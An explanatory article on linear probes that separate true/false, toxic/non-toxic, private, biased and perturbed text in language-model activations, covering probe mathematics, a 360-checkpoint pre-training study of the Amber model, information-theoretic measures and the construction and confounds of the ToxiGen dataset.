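# Linear Probes for Opposing Trustworthiness Concepts in Language Models

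## What is a linear probe, and which opposing concepts is it asked to tell apart?

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the internal state of a language model without changing the model. They collect two kinds of text, such as toxic and non-toxic comments, run each text through the model, record the numbers it computes internally, and fit a flat boundary between the two kinds. If the boundary also separates texts that weren't used to fit it, the recorded numbers contain information about which kind a text is. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), the method goes back to Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio in 2016.

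Researchers have since trained probes on many contrasts that affect whether people can trust a model: true against false statements, privacy-respecting against privacy-violating text, toxic against non-toxic, biased against fair, and clean against perturbed. The probes often score well, but it is much harder to determine what a good score means, and the answer depends on details of how the probe works.

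### From a sentence to one vector

A transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token gets a starting vector (a long list of numbers), which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step computes a weighted mix of information from the token and the tokens before it, and adds the result to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network then computes another term from that vector alone and adds it too. Researchers call the running sum for each token the "residual stream".

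An activation is the vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 activations, each containing 4,096 numbers. A probe needs one vector per text. Researchers can train a separate probe at each layer and compare them, but they still have to decide which token to use.

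Probes usually read the activation at the last token. In a model that generates text from left to right, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activation can depend on the whole text. In *Monkey Jump* (2026), probes on a late token identified the task with 82–90% accuracy at one layer, compared with 47–57% for probes on the first token.

The main alternative is mean pooling, which averages the activations of all T tokens, (h₁ + … + h_T)/T. A linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the vectors and then scores the average, or scores every token and averages the scores. As *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) points out, averaging dilutes a signal that only a few tokens carry, and one slur in a long paragraph would be such a signal. Using the last token also has a drawback, because its activation encodes which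 token it is. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) found that when they used the last word of each statement, those ending in "China" sometimes clustered together whether they were true or not. Their main results use the activation at the full stop. They chose that position because copying its activation from a run on a true statement into a run on a false one moved the model's output towards "true".

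Neither mean pooling nor using the last token is always better. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that mean pooling did slightly better on sentiment in three models, but the differences were not statistically significant. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) compared the two on tokens from the model's own responses. They performed about equally on data similar to the training set, but mean pooling did better on dissimilar data. A last-token probe that scores well on its own dataset may therefore still generalize less well than a mean-pooled one.

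### The probe and the difference of means

The probe scores the activation h as w·h + b, where w is a weight vector as long as h and b is a single number. The dot product w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h. The probe predicts class 1 when the score is above zero. The points that score exactly zero form a hyperplane, which is a line in two dimensions and a plane in three.

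Logistic regression is the most common way to find w and b. It converts the score s into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and looks for weights that make the training labels probable. With labels yᵢ of +1 and −1, it minimises

Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + λ‖w‖²

The last term is the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty is needed because, in 4,096 dimensions, a hyperplane can separate 4,097 points in general position under any labelling, even a random one. A perfect score on the training texts therefore means very little, so researchers report held-out accuracy, the share of examples not used in training that the probe classifies correctly.

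They often report the AUC as well, which is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance level. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't change with the threshold.

Subtracting the mean activation of class 0 from the mean activation of class 1 also gives a direction, with no optimisation. Marks and Tegmark build what they call mass-mean probes on this difference-of-means direction, d.

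An invented two-dimensional example compares the methods. It has three toxic and three non-toxic training texts, plus one held-out text of each kind. With λ = 0.1, logistic regression gives w ≈ (2.03, −1.46) and b = 0. The toxic training points average (1, 0) and the non-toxic ones (−1, 0), so the difference between the averages is d = (2, 0).

| Text | Activation | Logistic score | Difference-of-means score |
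|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, training | (−1, −2) | 0.89 | −2 |
| Toxic, training | (1, −1) | 3.49 | 2 |
| Toxic, training | (3, 3) | 1.71 | 6 |
| Non-toxic, training | (1, 2) | −0.89 | 2 |
| Non-toxic, training | (−1, 1) | −3.49 | −2 |
| Non-toxic, training | (−3, −3) | −1.71 | −6 |
| Toxic, held out | (2, 1) | 2.60 | 4 |
| Non-toxic, held out | (1, 0) | 2.03 | 2 |

Logistic regression classifies all six training points correctly. On the held-out pair, it classifies both texts as toxic, so held-out accuracy is 50%. The AUC is still 1.0 because the toxic text scores higher than the non-toxic one. A threshold of 2.3 instead of zero would have classified both correctly.

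The difference of means does the same on the held-out pair but gets only four of the six training points right. Three toxic and three non-toxic texts make nine pairs. The toxic text scores higher in six, ties in two, and scores lower in one. Ties count as half, so the training AUC is 7/9, or 0.78.

The two directions are about 36 degrees apart because the coordinates are correlated. Within each class, points with a high first coordinate tend to have a high second one too. The second coordinate averages zero in both classes, so d gives it no weight. But logistic regression gives it a large negative weight, because subtracting it cancels variation in the first coordinate that is unrelated to the label.

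Marks and Tegmark describe how w and d are related. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each class's own mean. Given unlimited data and the same covariance in both classes, logistic regression finds the direction Σ⁻¹d. In the example, Σ⁻¹d is (7, −5), which is within half a degree of the fitted w. Σ⁻¹d is sure to point the same way as d when the coordinates vary independently and by equal amounts within each class. A heavier penalty also moves w closer to d when the classes are equal in size.

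Real activations meet neither condition. A few coordinates of the residual stream take far larger values than the rest, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) notes that these outliers grow with model size. Scale matters because probe weights and difference-of-means vectors are different kinds of object, as *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains. Doubling one coordinate of every activation doubles that entry of d, but the matching entry of w has to halve to keep the scores the same. A probe refitted with a penalty on w will not make that adjustment exactly.

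Which direction to prefer depends on the purpose. Logistic regression is usually better for sorting more texts from the same source. On true and false statements, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports the highest accuracies for logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (a classifier that maximises the gap between the classes), with reasonable but lower accuracy for the difference of means. Marks and Tegmark argue for the difference of means when the purpose is to find where the model encodes a concept. If toxicity in the example lies along the horizontal axis, d recovers that axis and w misses it. But their argument assumes that the interfering feature varies independently of the label. If the toxic texts are also angrier on average, d will reflect anger as well as toxicity.

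### The five pairs

In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) use the same procedure for all five contrasts. They probe last-token activations and balance the classes, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. The example sentences below are invented but follow the form of each dataset.

| Area | Dataset | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | TruthfulQA, questions with true and false answers | True: "How long can a goldfish remember things? For months." | False: "How long can a goldfish remember things? For three seconds." |
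| Privacy | ConfAIde, plus similar text written by GPT-4 | Respecting: "The receptionist told Dana's doctor about her test result." | Violating: "The receptionist told Dana's employer about her test result." |
| Toxicity | ToxiGen, statements about minority groups | Non-toxic: "Many immigrants on our street run small shops." | Toxic: "Immigrants only come here to live off the rest of us." |
| Fairness | StereoSet, stereotypes about race, religion, profession and gender | Fair: "The engineer came in. He was funny and knew everyone." | Biased: "The engineer came in. He was awkward and had no friends." |
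| Robustness | SST-2, sentences from film reviews | Clean: "a warm and funny film" | Perturbed: "a waRm and fUnny filM" |

Qian and colleagues drew the list of areas from work on testing models. They cite two benchmark suites in which these categories recur: DecodingTrust (Boxin Wang and colleagues, 2023), which assesses GPT models, and TrustLLM (Lichao Sun and colleagues, 2024). They also included a sixth category, interpretability, which they treated as the tool for studying the other five.

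The pairs differ in what determines their labels. Whether the goldfish answer is true depends on facts about goldfish, and the privacy label depends on who receives the information. The robustness label depends only on capital letters, so a short script could assign it without understanding the sentence. "Trustworthiness" is a loose name for this last contrast, because a probe for it detects whether someone has altered the text, not whether the model still responds well to it. The same accuracy on two of these pairs could therefore reflect very different things inside the model.

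### The linear representation hypothesis and three claims

The usual reason to expect a flat boundary to work is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, found that the hypothesis is used in at least three senses. On the subspace reading, pairs of words that differ in one concept all differ along the same line, so "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man". On the measurement reading, a linear probe can recover the concept's value. On the intervention reading, adding a suitable vector changes that value in the output without changing other concepts.

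Park and colleagues prove that the three fit together under a particular way of measuring angles. But in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) observe that the proof covers only the model's final layer, while experiments mostly find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. They also list concepts that do not lie along a single line, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. These counterexamples disprove the claim that all features are linear, but weakening it to "some features are linear" makes it nearly impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues recommend making the claim about one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on named data.

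For any one of the five pairs, such as toxic and non-toxic text, there are three claims to keep apart:

1. The label can be decoded: a linear probe on the activations predicts it for held-out texts.
2. The model represents the concept: the direction tracks toxicity itself, and not something that happens to accompany toxicity in the dataset.
3. The model uses the concept: what it writes depends on that direction.

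Held-out accuracy directly measures only whether a probe can decode a concept from a model's activations, not whether the model represents that concept. Park and colleagues give a simple example. If French texts in a dataset were disproportionately about men, a probe for French could learn to rely partly on signs of male subjects, which would also raise its accuracy on held-out texts from the same dataset. Evidence for representation has to come from other tests, such as testing the probe on texts that lack the features that usually accompany the concept, or using control tasks, which measure how much a probe can learn from arbitrary labels.

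Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and note that a probe only addresses whether the representation has formed. An activation can contain information that has no effect on the output, so researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the activation, for example by steering, and observing what the model then writes.

A low score is also ambiguous, because the activations may contain the information under a different description from the one the researchers tried. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%.

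## How separable are the five pairs, and when in pre-training does this appear?

Pre-training is the first and longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. Developers train it to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers only after this stage. If a model's activations separate toxic from non-toxic text during pre-training, the separation can't come from the later safety training. Qian and colleagues tested for separation in all five pairs at 360 points in one model's pre-training, so their results show whether the pairs separate and when.

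### One model at 360 checkpoints

The model is Amber, which has 6.7 billion parameters. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) released it in *LLM360*, along with 360 checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Most developers release only the finished model.

At each checkpoint, Qian and colleagues trained a separate last-token probe for each of the 32 layers, randomly splitting the texts 4:1 into training and test sets. With 360 checkpoints, this makes 11,520 probes per dataset. Because each probe is trained from scratch, the results show whether some linear boundary separates the two classes at a given checkpoint and layer, but not whether the same boundary keeps working as training continues.

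The five datasets are again TruthfulQA (817 questions) for reliability, ToxiGen (statements about 13 minority groups) for toxicity, ConfAIde for privacy, StereoSet for fairness and SST-2 for robustness.

Probe accuracy rises over the early checkpoints for all five pairs, then fluctuates for the rest of pre-training. Qian and colleagues plot six layers (0, 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30), and layers 12 and 18 do better than the first and last. Across all 32 layers, accuracy peaks at around layer 18. They publish these accuracies only as curves, so the shapes are more reliable than values read off them. They use "linearly separable" to mean that held-out accuracy is high, not that a boundary classifies every text correctly.

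Two things could explain why probes do better on the middle layers. At the first layer, the last token has received information from the rest of the text only once. By the final layers, its activation is used to predict the next token, a task that may have little to do with whether the text is toxic or true.

Some of the later fluctuation may be noise. On a test set of 200 texts, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of about 2.5 percentage points, so two checkpoints with fresh random splits can differ by a few points by chance. The size of the test sets is also unclear. The main text describes a 4:1 split of each whole dataset, but an appendix describes setting half aside first and splitting the other half 4:1. With 1,000 texts, the probe would train on 800 under the first description and 400 under the second. A random split can also put a film-review sentence in the training set and its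 altered copy in the test set, so some test texts may not be entirely new to the probe.

Qian and colleagues repeated the probing on the first 60 checkpoints of OLMo-7B, a model from the research institute AI2, and found the same pattern. The result is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to Amber. It could still come from peculiarities of the datasets, because both models were tested on the same sentences.

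The replication also doesn't show what happens at other model sizes. Qian and colleagues say they used 7B models because larger models had no released checkpoints. But as Liu and colleagues note, the Pythia project had already released 154 checkpoints for model sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, so testing a somewhat larger model was possible.

### How early is "early"?

Amber was trained on 1,259 billion tokens in 360 equal chunks, with one checkpoint per chunk. One of Amber's developers confirms in *Inquiry on Open-Sourcing Model Checkpoints*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, that the checkpoints are equally spaced, so each one represents another 3.5 billion tokens. The main plot in Qian and colleagues' paper covers the first 80 checkpoints, or 280 billion tokens, which is 22% of Amber's training.

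That is early in Amber's training, but it is a lot of text. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens in total, so a Pythia model would have almost finished training by the point where the Amber plot ends. The result supports the claim that the pairs become separable well before the end of a long training run, but it doesn't show that a model needs only a little text.

By the first checkpoint, Amber had already gone through about 760 updates, each on 2,240 sequences of 2,048 tokens. The released checkpoints therefore include no untrained model to compare with, and the only baseline that Qian and colleagues mention is random guessing. Probes on an untrained network would be a more informative baseline, because the activations of a network with random weights still contain a good deal of information about which words are in a text, and a probe might reach well over 50% accuracy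 from that alone.

Problems in Amber's training may also have affected the curves. Liu and colleagues found that they had saved the initial checkpoints at a lower numerical precision than the model used in training, and they expect that this cost some accuracy. They also hadn't saved the state of the optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), so it restarted whenever they resumed training. The lower precision could exaggerate the early rise, and the optimizer restarts could add to the later fluctuation, but OLMo's similar curves suggest that neither explains the main pattern.

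Liu and colleagues tested every Amber checkpoint on the standard version of TruthfulQA, which scores the model's choice of answer. That score seems to fall as training proceeds, while the probe's accuracy on TruthfulQA rises and then roughly holds. These trends can coexist because the benchmark measures whether models repeat human falsehoods. A model that gets better at predicting what people write may also get better at predicting their mistakes, even while its activations distinguish those mistakes from the truth.

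Qian and colleagues tried to close this gap by adjusting the predictions of intermediate checkpoints. They subtracted the next-token predictions of the last pre-training checkpoint from those of AmberChat, the version of Amber trained for conversation, and added the difference to the intermediate checkpoints' predictions. Some of the adjusted checkpoints did better on TruthfulQA than AmberChat itself. The researchers take this as a sign that the intermediate checkpoints contained information they could not use in their answers. That may be so, but the added difference comes from a model with further training, so the better answers may come from that training instead of the information that the probe found.

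### Does rising accuracy mean more information?

The rising curves probably do not show a model gaining information about truth or toxicity in the technical sense of "information", and two standard results explain why.

Mutual information, written I(T;Y), measures in bits how much an activation T reduces uncertainty about a label Y. If half of the texts are toxic, the label has 1 bit of uncertainty before we know the activation. Knowing the activation leaves H(Y|T) bits of uncertainty, so I(T;Y) = 1 − H(Y|T).

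Fano's inequality puts an upper limit on the remaining uncertainty. Suppose that a probe is wrong with probability e. There are only two labels, so anyone who knows the probe's prediction and also learns whether it was right can work out the label. Learning whether it was right takes at most

h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

bits. The activation must therefore carry at least 1 − h(e) bits about the label. At 85% accuracy, h(0.15) is 0.61, which leaves at least 0.39 bits.

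| Probe accuracy | Least information about the label |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 0.12 bits |
| 85% | 0.39 bits |
| 95% | 0.71 bits |
| 99% | 0.92 bits |

These figures assume that the accuracy would hold for all texts of the same kind, not just the test set. They are also only lower bounds. Suppose the activations form four equal clusters at the corners of a square, with the toxic texts at two opposite corners. A straight line can classify at most three of the corners correctly, so the best linear probe has an accuracy of 75%, and Fano's inequality guarantees only 0.19 bits. But an activation's position determines its label exactly, so the true figure is 1 bit. Qian and colleagues say they study information as well as accuracy because of a related result by Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), that linear probing accuracy bounds estimates of mutual information.

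By the data-processing inequality, no computation on a text can add information about its label, so the information already in the text is the upper limit. This limit doesn't change during training because the test sentences are the same at all 360 checkpoints. If every text has one fixed label, the limit is 1 bit.

An untrained network's activations can already contain nearly all the available information about a text's label. Random weights almost always give different texts different activations, so the activation identifies the text and therefore the label. But extracting the label would take a classifier powerful enough to understand the text by itself. Training lets the model do more of that work. For example, the model stores knowledge about goldfish in its weights, and applying it can move the activations for true and false statements about goldfish to opposite sides of a flat boundary.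 Rising probe accuracy therefore shows that the label has become easier to read, not that the activations contain more information about it.

Probes can do better on the middle layers than on the first without violating the data-processing inequality, which applies to the activations of all tokens together. A probe that reads only the last token can have more information available at a later layer, because attention has brought in more from the earlier tokens.

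### What Qian and colleagues measured as mutual information

Qian and colleagues also tried to track information more directly. For each dataset, they compared three things:

- **X**, the activations at the first layer, which stand in for the input texts;
- **T**, the activations at the layer under study;
- **Y**, the labels.

They followed how strongly T depends on X and how strongly T depends on Y, and they call these quantities I(T,X) and I(T,Y). But mutual information is very hard to estimate for vectors with thousands of entries, so they used a substitute, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). For n texts, the calculation has four steps:

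1. Compute the similarity of every pair of texts at layer T, as exp(−‖tᵢ − tⱼ‖²/2σ²). This is 1 if the two activations are identical and close to 0 if they are far apart compared with σ. The results form an n × n table.
2. Make the same kind of table for the other variable, X or Y.
3. Centre each table by subtracting its row and column averages and adding back its overall average.
4. Multiply the matching entries of the two tables, add up the products, and divide by (n − 1)².

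HSIC is high when texts that are similar in one table also tend to be similar in the other. With unlimited data and this kind of similarity measure, it is zero only when the two variables are independent, so it is a reasonable test for any dependence between them, but it doesn't measure how many bits they share.

An invented example with two toxic and two non-toxic texts shows the difference. Two labels have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The activations are identical within each group in the table.

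| Arrangement of the four activations | HSIC with the label | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and non-toxic groups, far apart (similarity 0) | 0.44 | 1 bit |
| Toxic and non-toxic groups, close together (similarity 0.9) | 0.04 | 1 bit |
| Two groups with one toxic and one non-toxic text each | 0 | 0 bits |

A linear probe would score 100% on both of the top two arrangements, but HSIC is ten times as high for the one with the larger gap.

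I(T,Y) rises through pre-training for all five datasets, with some fluctuation on ToxiGen, and is highest in the middle layers. I(T,X) first rises and then falls. Qian and colleagues interpret this pattern as two phases. In "fitting", the model learns to represent the texts, so both quantities grow. In "compression", which lasts much longer, it discards irrelevant details of the texts and keeps what relates to the label.

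The released checkpoints show only a decline in I(T,X), not the rise. Qian and colleagues report that this contradicted the two-phase pattern they knew from earlier work, so they suspected that the rise came before the first checkpoint. They trained a new model from random weights on the first chunk of Amber's data, saved checkpoints more often, and found the rise. This was a sensible test of a prediction that could have failed. The result means that "fitting" takes up at most the first 3.5 billion tokens, or 0.3% of training. Probe accuracy keeps rising over the released checkpoints, so most of the visible improvement in the probes happens during what they call compression.

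Another, simpler possibility is that I(T,X) rose and then fell because the activations grew while σ stayed the same, without any change in their relative positions. Qian and colleagues chose σ by searching between 50 and 400. If an untrained model's activations are only about 2 apart, then even with σ = 50 every pair has a similarity above 0.999. The table of similarities is almost constant, so centring removes nearly everything and HSIC is close to zero, even if the activations identify every text perfectly. As the activations grew, differences between texts would begin to register and HSIC would rise. If they kept growing, each text would end up similar only to itself, and HSIC would drop to 1/(n − 1), which is 0.001 for 1,000 texts.

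Whether this happened in Amber depends on how much the activations grew and whether Qian and colleagues adjusted σ between checkpoints. Growth alone doesn't easily explain why I(T,Y) keeps rising, but the probes suggest that it rises because the two classes move apart. The decline in I(T,X) is harder to interpret because X is itself an activation, so it also changes during training unless it comes from one fixed checkpoint. If X does change, I(T,X) could fall because of changes in the first layer as well as because a deeper layer discards information.

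### Do language models compress during training?

"Fitting" and "compression" come from the information bottleneck theory of deep learning, which Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky proposed in 2015. In this theory, a good internal representation Z of an input X keeps only what helps to predict the target Y. It minimises

I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z),

where β sets how much weight prediction gets compared with compression. Training first increases the information about the target and then removes irrelevant information about the input, and the theory credits the removal for the network's ability to generalise.

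*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) describes how this idea became disputed. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported both phases in 2017 in small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. In 2019, Andrew Saxe and colleagues questioned how general the finding was, because the compression phase can depend on the network's nonlinearity, the function each unit applies to its input. The same year, Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues argued that networks can generalise without compression.

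The tanh nonlinearity can have this effect. Its outputs lie between −1 and 1, and as the weights grow, most of them crowd towards those extremes. An estimator that sorts outputs into bins then puts nearly all of them in the outermost bins and gives a lower estimate of the information, even though the exact outputs may still differ for every input. This objection is similar to the one about σ, because in both cases a change in the size of the numbers can look like a loss of information.

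Conklin and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scaling every activation to length 1, so that only its direction counted, and measuring how the directions were spread over a set of random reference points. They applied this method to checkpoints of OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters. X was the tokens before a given position, and Y was the tokens after it. In the 7B model, the activations first gained information about both, then slowly lost information about the preceding tokens while keeping what helped to predict the following ones. The activations came closest to optimal compression as the model's prediction error levelled off. The 32B model showed the same two phases, but the 1B model didn't reach optimal compression.

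This is better evidence for a late compression phase than the HSIC curves, but here the target Y is the text that comes next, not whether a sentence is toxic or true. A model that compresses well for prediction could keep or discard information about a trustworthiness label, depending on how much the label helps to predict text. Conklin and colleagues also studied a label closer to the five pairs, which of two texts people preferred. Across 47 models, the amount of information the activations held about this preference correlated with benchmark performance at r = 0.76. Because this result compares different models, it doesn't show when the information became available in any one of them.

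A purely geometric measure gives a different sequence. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) studies how the variance in last-token activations is spread across directions. Its measure is an effective number of directions, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give 1.4.

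In OLMo-2 models and in Pythia models of up to 12B parameters, this number first collapses while the learning rate (the size of each update) rises. It then grows, often to two or three times its value, as the models pick up short word sequences from their training data. Finally it shrinks again, and the models get better at questions that depend on longer contexts. Li and colleagues found the same three phases in the intermediate layers.

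These phases don't line up with the ones in Amber. Amber's learning rate ramped up for 2,000 updates, or about 9 billion tokens, and I(T,X) was already falling after 3.5 billion. If Amber followed the same course as OLMo-2 and Pythia, all of "fitting" happened during the initial collapse, and "compression" includes a long period when the activations were spreading out. The studies found that training has phases, but they use "compression" for different events, so the later results don't confirm the interpretation of the Amber curves.

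Li and colleagues also removed the ten directions with the most variance from OLMo-2-7B's activations. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, barely changed, from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 15.5%. Much of what the model needs to answer these questions therefore lies in directions with less variance. HSIC compares whole activations by distance, so the directions with the most variance dominate it. A linear probe can give a large weight to a direction with little variance, so it can detect a difference that hardly affects HSIC.

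### When do individual features form?

Probes can only find concepts that researchers labelled in advance. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a crosscoder, which needs no labels. It breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active on any given token. The features are the same for every checkpoint, but each feature has a separate vector at each one, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present at that point in training.

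To check this indicator, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes at each checkpoint to predict when a feature was active. The probes made fewer errors where the vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between errors and length. The lengths can therefore indicate when each feature becomes linearly readable, as Qian and colleagues' curves do for the five labels.

Ge and colleagues studied 32 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. Some features were present at random initialisation and gradually faded, which is another reason to use an untrained model as a baseline for the five pairs. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2.1 billion tokens. Until then, the models had mainly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow one another.

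More elaborate features came later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000, or roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. Features that recognise a repeated sequence, and those that depend on the wider context, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, or 21 to 210 billion tokens. In a sample of 100 features that Claude Sonnet 4 rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was 0.31, so complexity explains only about a tenth of the variation in timing.

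The 280 billion tokens in the main plot for Amber would cover this entire range, if token counts can be compared between the two models at all. Rising probe accuracy over that period could come from simple features, complex ones, or both in turn. A probe for altered capital letters may need only features of individual tokens, while separating true answers from false ones should take more, unless the wording of the answers reveals the label. The similar shape of the five curves is therefore weak evidence that the model learned five concepts at the same time.

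The vectors also changed direction. For most features, those from before step 1,000 were nearly at right angles to those from after it. A concept direction from the beginning of training would therefore be of little use later, even if new probes trained at both points scored equally well. After step 1,000 the vectors rotated only slowly, and those at the end of training still resembled the ones from just after that step.

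Features can also change what they respond to. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compared Pythia checkpoints taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. One feature present at both early checkpoints responded to the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". Later features responded to whole grammatical groups, such as nouns formed from verbs, and this shift from particular tokens to general categories continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. Probes for the five pairs could change in a similar way. For example, a toxicity probe might have the same accuracy at checkpoints 80 and 360 while relying on particular words at the first and sentence meaning at the second. To detect this change, researchers would have to test both checkpoints on toxic statements without the usual toxic words and on harmless statements that contain them.

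## What does a probe pick up when it separates toxic from non-toxic text?

What a probe picks up depends on its training texts. Probes trained on internet comments rely heavily on insults and swear words. ToxiGen, the dataset that Qian and colleagues used, contains very few of these, so a probe trained on it has to rely on something else. That could be hostility towards a minority group, but it could also be the style of the text or how favourably it describes the group.

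### Four meanings of "toxic"

A "toxic" label can mean that a text contains abusive words, that it expresses or implies hostility towards a group, that human raters judged it toxic, or that an automatic classifier scored it as toxic. The invented sentences below show how these criteria can give the same text different labels. The last two columns are guesses about how raters and a typical classifier would respond.

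| Sentence | Abusive word? | Hostile to a group? | Raters | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "This damn printer has jammed again." | Yes | No | Harmless | May score it high because of "damn" |
| "They're fine as neighbours, but you wouldn't want one as your boss." | No | Yes | Harmful | May score it low |
| "Women are naturally caring, so they make wonderful nurses." | No | Arguably | Divided | Probably scores it low |
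| "My cousin is a gay Muslim, and we cook together on Sundays." | No | No | Harmless | May score it high because of the group names |

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) found that five existing classifiers flagged harmless statements that mention minorities and missed hostile ones that contain no abusive words. One flagged statement says only that child abuse, racism and sexism are wrong. The classifier errors in the table follow the same pattern.

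Human ratings are also an imperfect standard. Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 statements, then sorted the ratings into non-toxic, ambiguous and toxic. All three raters agreed on 55% of the statements, and at least two agreed on 93%. A probe's label for a borderline statement may therefore be counted as wrong but still match one rater's judgment.

Some researchers take their labels from a classifier instead. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), which trains a model against its own toxicity probes, labels a response toxic if a separate classifier scores it at least 0.5. A probe trained on such labels learns to predict the classifier's labels, including the mistaken ones.

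### How ToxiGen came about

In datasets collected from social media, the name of a group often predicts the toxicity label. Hartvigsen and colleagues cite one in which over 93% of mentions of Jewish people were toxic. To break this link, they had the language model GPT-3 write roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements about each of 13 minority groups.

The researchers prompted GPT-3 with example sentences about one group, and it generated a similar one. The harmless examples came from blogs and news articles, and the toxic ones came from hate forums and Reddit. The researchers added the best outputs to the examples and repeated the process, which produced 274,186 statements. For 14,174 of them, they also steered GPT-3 towards words that would make a toxicity classifier rate hostile statements as harmless and harmless ones as toxic.

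Each statement in the full dataset is labeled toxic or harmless according to the prompt that produced it, but GPT-3 didn't always follow the prompt. In a check on 125 prompts, raters agreed with the label for 95% of statements from harmless prompts and only 68% of those from toxic prompts. For statements written to mislead the classifier, the figures were 92% and 40%. A probe trained on the prompt labels would therefore partly learn to detect which kind of prompt GPT-3 was given, even when the statement itself was innocuous.

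Qian and colleagues used a smaller, filtered version of the dataset from *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (2023). It draws on about 10,000 statements that three raters each scored for toxicity from 1 to 5. The filter kept only statements where all the raters agreed on the group being discussed. They didn't have to agree on toxicity, so the filter doesn't remove borderline cases. Qian and colleagues don't say what score counts as toxic.

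The harmless statements in this version are neutral or favourable remarks about a group, and they don't necessarily contradict the stereotypes in the hostile ones. A probe that only detected whether a sentence was positive or negative about its subject could therefore separate the two well.

### Which other cues could separate the classes?

Hartvigsen and colleagues' statistics for the full dataset rule out some simple cues, such as swear words and slurs, which are too rare to separate the classes well. Toxic and harmless statements differ most in their use of profanity when they are about Asian people, where 6.1% of the toxic statements and 0.3% of the harmless ones contain a word from a list of profanities. Given equal numbers of each, a rule that flagged every statement with such a word would classify only 53% of them correctly.

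Length is also a poor cue. Toxic statements about women average 81 characters and harmless ones 64, but toxic statements about Asian people average 77 and harmless ones 93. Across all 13 groups, toxic statements average 87 characters and harmless ones 90, a tiny difference compared with the spread within each class.

Group names don't predict the prompt labels because each group has about as many toxic statements as harmless ones. This balance may not hold when the labels come from human ratings instead. If raters found half of the statements about one group toxic but only a fifth of those about another, the group's name would help predict the label. Qian and colleagues balanced the two classes overall, but they don't mention balancing them within each group.

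Style is harder to rule out as an explanation. GPT-3 imitated its examples, so the toxic statements may sound like forum posts and the harmless ones like news articles. Hartvigsen and colleagues also found that most statements presented as fact were non-toxic. A probe could use this difference in tone to separate the two classes without detecting hostility.

The researchers' experiments with full classifiers suggest that something specific to ToxiGen helps separate its toxic from non-toxic text. HateBERT, a classifier for abusive language, had an AUC of only 0.57 on the statements with human ratings, barely better than chance. This was partly because the researchers had written some of the statements to fool it, but a second classifier they had not targeted also scored 0.57. After further training on ToxiGen, HateBERT reached 0.96 on these statements but only 0.66 to 0.71 on three datasets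 of human-written text. If it had mainly learned to recognise hostility towards groups, it should have done better on the human-written text. But those datasets also differ in how they define toxicity, so style may not explain the whole gap.

Constructing matched pairs can introduce new cues. *DESTEIN* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) generated 10,000 texts with GPT-2, selected the 500 most toxic and used GPT-4 to rewrite them politely. It then trained probes to distinguish the originals from the rewrites. The two versions have similar meanings but come from different models, so a probe could learn to tell GPT-2's writing from GPT-4's. *DESTEIN* reduced this risk by discarding pairs in which one text was much more probable than the other. But it also added different prompts to the toxic and non-toxic texts, and if the probes' inputs included these prompts, the probes could have used them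 to predict the label.

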